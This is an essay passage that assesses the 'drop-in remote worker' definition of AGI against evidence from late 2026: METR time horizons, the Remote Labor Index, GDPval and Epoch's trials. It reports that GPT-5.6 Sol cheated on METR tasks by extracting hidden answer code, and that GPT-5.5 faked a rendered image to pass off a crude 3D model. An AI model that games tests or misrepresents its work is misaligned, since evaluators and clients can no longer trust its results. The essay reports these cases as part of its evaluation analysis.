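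Finally, someone has to decide whether the milestone has been reached. The creator of the Manifold market was betting in it himself. He promised to explain his reasoning and to hand over the final decision if necessary, but one trader withdrew anyway because any set of criteria would leave judgement calls. Others had traded despite a warning in capital letters that the definition wasn't ready. Scholars also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After an essay in *Nature* claimed that it had, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

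The decision that AGI has been achieved can also be worth a great deal of money. *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter post from 2026, reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft originally allowed OpenAI's board alone to declare that it had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. The post also reports that the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032 on April 27, 2026, which would mean they no longer need to agree on what AGI is.

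### Ability and ease of adoption

The word "drop-in" combines what a system can do with how easily a firm can start using it, and a more capable system can be harder to adopt. Suppose another company offers a system that answers all 1,000 cases correctly with no checking, but the software company must first spend eight months moving its customers to a new help page, rewriting its manuals and putting each customer's records in the same format. This system is clearly more capable than the agent, but it isn't drop-in, so on a strict reading the weaker agent is closer to the milestone.

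An AI system could also become a drop-in worker without improving. If every firm wrote down what its staff know and organized its records, an existing agent might fit into any of them. Someone who had predicted the date of the milestone from trends in AI ability would then be wrong, because the change came from how firms keep information.

Human organisations may also be the wrong place to put a very able AI. Second Thoughts observes that people still assign the work and AI does isolated parts of it. Once AI systems do most of the higher-level work, the person in charge might find every morning that two weeks' worth of work had been done overnight. A firm would have to reorganise around these systems to get the full benefit, because using them as ordinary employees would waste most of what they could do.

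Kapoor and Narayanan are "extremely skeptical" of agents as "drop-in replacements" that let a business skip careful evaluation and the work of fitting AI into its routines. They point to code editors such as Cursor, whose useful innovation was an interface that lets programmers check AI-written code at different levels of detail. The interface made AI easier to use without improving the model.

Support work is one of the likelier exceptions. Many firms already hand it to outside contractors, which has required them to write scripts, agree on standards and have someone check samples of the work. An AI could take the contractor's place with little further change. The wholesaler has no such arrangement for its clerk, who has never had to explain the job to anyone.

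The remedy is to record both the date when a system could do a job after any reasonable preparation and the date when it could do the job with no more preparation than a new employee needs. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a sudden economic jump depends on the second date coming soon after the first.

### A worker who learns

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks descriptions of AI as a worker miss what makes workers valuable. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

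He based this partly on more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He gave them short, text-only tasks, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him that they stayed at five. When he wrote an essay with a model, it began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing things for themselves.

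Patel compared the usual remedy, written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to office work, since much of a clerk's job can be written down and saxophone technique can't. But it does show the weakness of the stored notes that companies sell as onboarding. Second Thoughts makes the same complaint: "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job."

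Patel concluded that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years because companies could collect enough data on each task.

He also offered two milestones he would bet on at even odds. By 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as a person for any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. The second milestone is in some ways a better standard than the drop-in worker, because an employer learns very little about a recruit on the first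 day. But it takes longer to check, and people could still disagree about whether an AI had done "as well as a human would".

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but disputed its main argument. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and he saw no reason AI couldn't do the same through reinforcement learning. Current systems were worse than people at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but they were improving in both respects. He also thought that a little extra training would probably fix Patel's podcast problems, and that something else was holding AI back on most useful tasks. AI systems could not yet match programmers given three hours, too short a time for learning on the job to matter much.

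In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI an even chance of learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, because he expected AI to speed up its own development once it could program better than humans. Progress that seemed likely to take until 2032 might then take months.

Patel returned to the subject in December with a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces. Companies were paying to train models in advance on skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which training a model to use Excel once and then running a million copies may be worth the money even if none of them learns anything new. Such a model could become an excellent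 support agent for popular software and still be unable to do the job at the wholesaler.

If AI does learn to learn, Patel expects the gains to be enormous, because many copies could do different jobs and pool what they learned. Second Thoughts doubts that pooling would be simple. Training one copy as an accountant and another as a therapist would change the same model in different ways, and combining the changes might damage both. The accountant would also have learned its clients' secrets, which somebody would have to remove. Patel doesn't expect the ability to arrive in one step. In December, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

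### An eager fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, arguing that by the usual meaning of AGI, "a human being is not an AGI." People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by learning throughout their lives.

Sutskever therefore imagined building something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, who knows very little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Putting it to work would involve a period of trial and error, "as opposed to you dropping the finished thing". Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and that it would join an organisation as a human worker might. Sutskever agreed with both points.

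His picture conflicts with "drop-in" only if the phrase means a worker who arrives fully trained. Aschenbrenner wanted his AI to go through onboarding like a new hire, and Nilsson had asked for educable systems in 2005. Human recruits need time to learn too, and Patel guessed in the same conversation that people who join Sutskever's company probably become worth their cost after about six months.

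It is unclear when to judge whether a system has met the milestone. On its first day, Sutskever's fifteen-year-old would fail every criterion in the table of verdicts. A year later, it might pass all of them without its makers having released anything new. A forecaster would have to decide whether AGI arrived when the company built the learner or when the learner became good at the work, and how long a probation period to allow. Six months would be reasonable, since people already accept probation periods of that length for new employees.

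### Many services and no colleague

Years before anyone wrote about drop-in workers, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that nobody needed an artificial person. He observes that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Society needs a way to keep adding services, and AI can increasingly do the work of developing them. A collection of services that includes developing new ones could eventually cover everything an AGI could do, without any one system that does it all.

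He concluded that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". He argued that companies and armies would have good reason to prefer separate services, because engineers can test them one at a time and use them to check each other's work.

In Drexler's picture, the support desk might use one program to sort the questions, another to search the manuals, a third to write replies and a fourth to look for mistakes. Together they could do the work of all five employees, though no single program would be an AI colleague. A forecaster waiting for such a colleague could miss the automation of office work. Cotra had allowed for this when she said that a virtual human was not necessary for transformative AI.

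Second Thoughts makes a good counterargument to Drexler, though it wasn't written in response to him. Large projects don't divide neatly into parts. A programmer who finishes one part also understands the problem slightly better, and twenty such small lessons may lead her to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, no agent accumulates the lessons that could prompt that rethinking. The argument is stronger for month-long projects than for support cases.

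Drexler's concessions also reduce the conflict. He argued against a single AGI that modifies itself and pursues its own goals, and a remote worker needn't be one. He counted useful agents with limited abilities as one kind of service, and included a service that coordinates the others behind a "seamless interface". An employer who sends messages to that interface and gets finished work back couldn't tell the service from a colleague, and Aschenbrenner's definition would cover it. The difference between a single agent and a set of coordinated services would matter mainly to whoever has to make the system safe.

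### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the search for a better definition. They argue that the nuclear bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property, because no level of ability has special significance and its effects depend on how firms and governments respond. People could therefore only identify a system as AGI in retrospect.

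They expect those effects to take decades, as happened with electricity, computing and the internet. Before AI can change an industry, people have to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise companies and settle the law. They note that even the industrial revolution produced average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because the growth lasted so long.

Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to escape this history of slow reorganisation, but that assumes someone will build a system that firms can use without reorganising, which is the point in dispute. The history can't settle that question, and the best evidence would be a few ordinary firms using such a system.

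Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power is a bigger problem for the remote worker as a milestone. Capability is an AI's ability to solve a problem set for it, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. They find both in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, where proving theorems is a capability but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that people choose to grant. A remote worker's email account, passwords and authority to issue refunds are also powers. Two companies could therefore have the same model, and only the one that let it issue refunds would have a remote worker. People face the same limit. Lacking a password doesn't make a clerk less able, and an employer can test her ability by giving her one for a trial period.

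They also claim that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. A job test can have implications, though, if people decide beforehand what will follow from it, as Anthropic did when it tied security measures to the replacement of a junior researcher. This example doesn't so much refute their essay as fit a concession in it. They admit that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself and want early warning of it, but say that definitions of AGI don't provide any. Anthropic's threshold concerned only AI research and didn't depend on the term "AGI".

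### Two definitions without a job

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which replaces the single milestone with a grid that rates systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper levels. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent.

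The grid deals with the support agent better than any of the four criteria do. It can place the agent as a narrow system, perhaps a Competent one, without reducing the question to whether it is AGI. "Levels of AGI" also grades autonomy separately, so the need for a person to check one answer in ten is recorded without affecting the performance level. Comparing systems with skilled adults is less vague than using Altman's "median human". Like the remote worker, the grid depends on what a system does, not how it does it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required.

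The framework is worse at describing a job, because a system could match the median skilled adult on most of a clerk's tasks, one at a time, and still fail to remember on Thursday that a supplier hasn't replied. Somebody also has to choose the tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company that wrote the framework, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to having only two grades of generality and propose five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

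The creator of the Manifold market turned to this framework in April 2025, after he had trouble using the remote worker to define AGI. He thought the framework defined AGI well. He wrote that he only had to choose between the Competent, Expert and Virtuoso levels, a choice that could easily move the answer by years.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their approach on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many tests and using statistics to see which abilities go together. The theory divides thinking into broad areas, ten of which Hendrycks and his co-authors use. They give AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists give people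 and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Anyone with the tests can check the score, without waiting for an employer to hire the system or a regulator to allow it. The score doesn't change when wages fall, and it separates ability from ease of adoption, which the term "drop-in" combines. It also shows what a system lacks, such as a good memory, which is more informative than knowing that a company decided not to hire it.

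But psychologists developed the theory by studying people, and abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. Tests also have more clearly defined questions and answers than work does. Second Thoughts gives the example of code that produces the right output, and so counts as correct, but duplicates code from elsewhere in the program and makes the whole harder to maintain. The test result would not reflect this problem, which an employer would discover after a few months.

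The total score can also mislead. A support agent that works only in writing would lose marks because it can't hear, but it would still do its job. If the ten areas count equally, a system with full marks in nine and none in storing new memories would score 90%, yet the wholesaler's owner would have to explain the business to it again every morning.

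## How much of the 2024 forecast has come true?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so in late 2026 it still had about a year left. He expected a chatbot to become a colleague once it could work for much longer, use a computer as people do, and get to know an employer's business. AI has improved unevenly at these, and the evidence of progress is much stronger for working longer than for getting to know a business.

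### Working alone for weeks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can manage. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so a model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may need far less time. An employer would want better odds, but if β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, or about three hours.

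Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. For a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only a lower limit of 16 hours.

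Cheating caused another problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, though METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. The owner of the furniture wholesaler would face the same difficulty if she left an agent alone with the accounts, because the agent could make the ledger balance by cheating.

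Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next results, from a new set with much longer tasks, on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach two weeks by about March 2027 and three months by the end of 2027, so models would reach Aschenbrenner's "weeks" before his deadline.

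The results were worse for open-ended work. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on tasks that call for judgement and have no checkable answer, and much of a remote worker's job is like that. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its earlier tasks differed from real ones. A computer could score all of them, none involved working with anyone else, and mistakes were penalised in very few. The wholesaler's clerk works with suppliers all day, and one payment to the wrong account can cost more than a month of good work earns.

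In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. These data are more relevant than METR's chart to a claim about workers, but staff choose which tasks to give the AI. They may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

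### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner expected computer use to be the most straightforward improvement, but agents were still bad at it in early 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer describes trying to have AI agents move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter service Substack. The task takes a person about two hours. Anthropic's Claude, working through a browser, couldn't copy all the text at once. It first copied the article block by block, and on a second attempt began reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

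The same article reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to work by looking at a screen. A horizon of five hours would shrink to three to eight minutes. These shorter horizons were also doubling about twice a year, and at that rate they would reach 40 to 100 minutes by the end of 2027. Even if they doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach only 4 to 10 hours by then.

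Agents have improved since then. OpenAI's September announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a new high in computer and browser use, though the company is describing its own product. Agents can also avoid the screen when a program accepts typed commands or connects directly to other software. This helps most at firms with modern systems, since a small wholesaler may well have an accounting program that only accepts clicks.

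### Getting to know the business

A model can read a firm's documents or search stored notes about it, much as Aschenbrenner hoped. It is less clear that models get better at a job with practice, as new employees do.

The Epoch writer also tried a small version of onboarding, giving Claude Opus 4.5 survey data for an article and earlier articles from which to learn the newsletter's style. Its first draft had no charts or links and left out some of the survey questions. The writer then gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude added the charts and links but introduced new faults, and the writer preferred to start again from scratch. Many new employees would also write a poor first article. The trial didn't test whether Claude's tenth would have been any better, and Dwarkesh Patel's objection that models don't learn on the job is about that kind of improvement.

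Researchers have done more to measure whether a model can find what it needs in an unfamiliar workplace. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor with 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each task comes with files that include duplicates and half-finished work for unrelated clients. Experts need about two hours for a typical task. By February 2026 the best model, Opus 4.6, had scored 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect it could have done better with a simpler set of tools, since the test gave it 79.

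But in APEX-Agents, an agent gets one set of instructions, does the work and receives a score. It can't ask questions or apply what it learned to later work. The same is true of the two benchmarks below, so none of the three can show whether an AI gets to know a business.

### Do clients accept the work?

In October 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, introduced the Remote Labor Index to test AI on real freelance projects. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025).

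The 240 projects come from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, who supplied work they had already done for paying clients. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music, data analysis and web applications. In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

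In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human experts compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Three experts judge each project, and the majority decides. They agree 94.4% of the time.

| AI system | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 2.50% | 6 |
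| Claude Opus 4.6, using Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

The rate has grown more than sixfold. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher figure, 16.1%. The difference is unimportant because, with only 240 projects, chance could move the score four or five percentage points either way. Both figures are somewhat below the 20–30% range that Manifold traders thought most likely for 2026.

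Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. Agents in the first round had an hour and $30 for each project. By the time of Fable 5's test, they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, three times that of the other models. If every project used the full budget, each acceptable one would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was probably lower, since the testers set the limit high enough that most projects would finish before reaching it. But a client would also have to pay somebody to find the 38 acceptable projects among the 240.

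Judging this work is difficult for a machine. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human experts. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have had to open the model to notice. Operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the AI worker.

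The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons for the index but couldn't, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In his table of tokens, Aschenbrenner treated longer work as harder. METR's results support that for software, but it doesn't hold across the index's freelance projects.

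The index excludes remote projects that need direct contact with a client, such as customer service and tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge. Even a score of 100% would be weak evidence that an AI could do the job of the wholesaler's clerk, who spends much of the week writing to suppliers.

### From office tasks to an office job

AI scores much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation in Excel. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

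Brand and Burnham report that the best model by February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro. Experts preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in 14%. Aschenbrenner had expected AI to "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, which was a good forecast for self-contained office tasks. OpenAI, which also sells the models being tested, has since built a successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra.

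Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that benchmarks like GDPval are poor guides to job losses. GDPval was expensive and carefully made, which made it the benchmark most likely to give early warning, yet AI had matched the experts on it while the economic effects were still small. Epoch attributed this to the need to run tests quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end over the messy work that fills most jobs.

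The timing weakens this argument. GPT-5.2 was about two months old when Epoch published, and firms take far longer to change how they work. Small effects on employment could mean that the benchmark was misleading, or that the ability was real but employers hadn't yet acted on it. Epoch also tried AI on its own work, which is better evidence because the result doesn't depend on how quickly employers act.

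Besides the two tasks above, the Epoch writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked, but many of its numbers were wrong. The writer then estimated when AI would manage each task on the first attempt.

| Task from a job at Epoch AI | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
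| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Two of the three even-chance dates fall after Aschenbrenner's deadline. Even then, the writer didn't expect to lose the job, because other parts of it would fill the time. For example, if AI learned to prepare good podcast questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

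Epoch repeated the exercise in November with stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI abilities. This comes close to asking an employer whether it would hire the AI. But Epoch is only one employer, and a research institute may be harder to please than a firm that needs routine paperwork done.

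### The AI researcher

Aschenbrenner's account of what would follow AGI depended on AI doing the work of an AI researcher or engineer. So far, AI has done better at the engineering. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to check automatically, as one would expect from METR's November results.

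AI can speed up research without taking over anyone's job. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR reported on November 5 that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which people were using mainly as a research assistant, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

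This fits the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower scenario. The speed-up is stronger evidence for his view than any he could offer in 2024. But METR measured it with benchmark scores, so the measurement may overstate progress on work that benchmarks miss. The speed-up also comes from a company that builds AI and has strong reasons to reorganise around it.

### Has there been a sonic boom?

Aschenbrenner predicted a "sonic boom", a sudden jump in economic value once the drop-in worker arrived. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief in Sherwood News, and over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Their combined revenue is about half of one per cent of the $20 trillion that Ege Erdil estimated the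 world spends on remote workers' wages.

The share of US firms using AI has grown more slowly, from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey results that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled while the number of firms using AI grew by less than a quarter. Existing customers were presumably buying much more AI, though some of the revenue comes from individuals and from firms abroad.

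Large firms have moved further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In October the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the largest technology firms (Linford, 2026, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*).

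Upwork should be one of the first places where drop-in AI workers show up, because a client there can replace a freelancer on the next project without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, as SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one.

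A fall of 7% in more than three years is modest, but when the study ended, the best AI on the Remote Labor Index could complete only about 4% of projects, so clients couldn't have replaced many freelancers with it. Later evidence points to a change in the work that clients want. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on projects that involve AI. Both companies benefit from that finding, and it doesn't show what happened to freelancers who lost work.

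On the whole, this looks much more like slow integration than the arrival of drop-in workers. Large firms are expanding their use of agents without much effect on profit, and the share of freelance projects that AI completes acceptably has risen in steps. If it keeps rising that way, firms will hand over work piece by piece and there may never be a boom. But the evidence can't rule one out, because both Aschenbrenner and his critics would expect flat profits in 2026. The Census question also doesn't distinguish between a firm that uses AI to edit emails and one that has replaced its support desk with AI.

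The verdicts below describe late 2026, about a year before his deadline.

| Claim in the 2024 essay | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to professionals' on most GDPval tasks | Met for self-contained tasks |
| AI works independently for weeks | About one working week on METR's tasks, at even odds; no model met the standard on work that needs judgement | Partly met |
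| AI uses a computer as a person does | Agents can operate a screen, but in early 2026 they were slow and unreliable at it | Partly met |
| A firm can onboard AI like a new hire | AI reads documents and stored notes; benchmarks with a single set of instructions can't show learning on the job | Partly met for reading, cannot be told for learning |
| Something like a drop-in remote worker exists | None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee | Not met |
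| AI can do basically all remote jobs | The best score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, and the index leaves out work with clients | Not met |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Agents did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues, but the original authors rejected the research; Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed with people in charge | Partly met |
| Economic value jumps when the drop-in worker arrives | Revenue has grown fast, use by firms slowly, and profits outside big technology firms hardly at all | Cannot be told |
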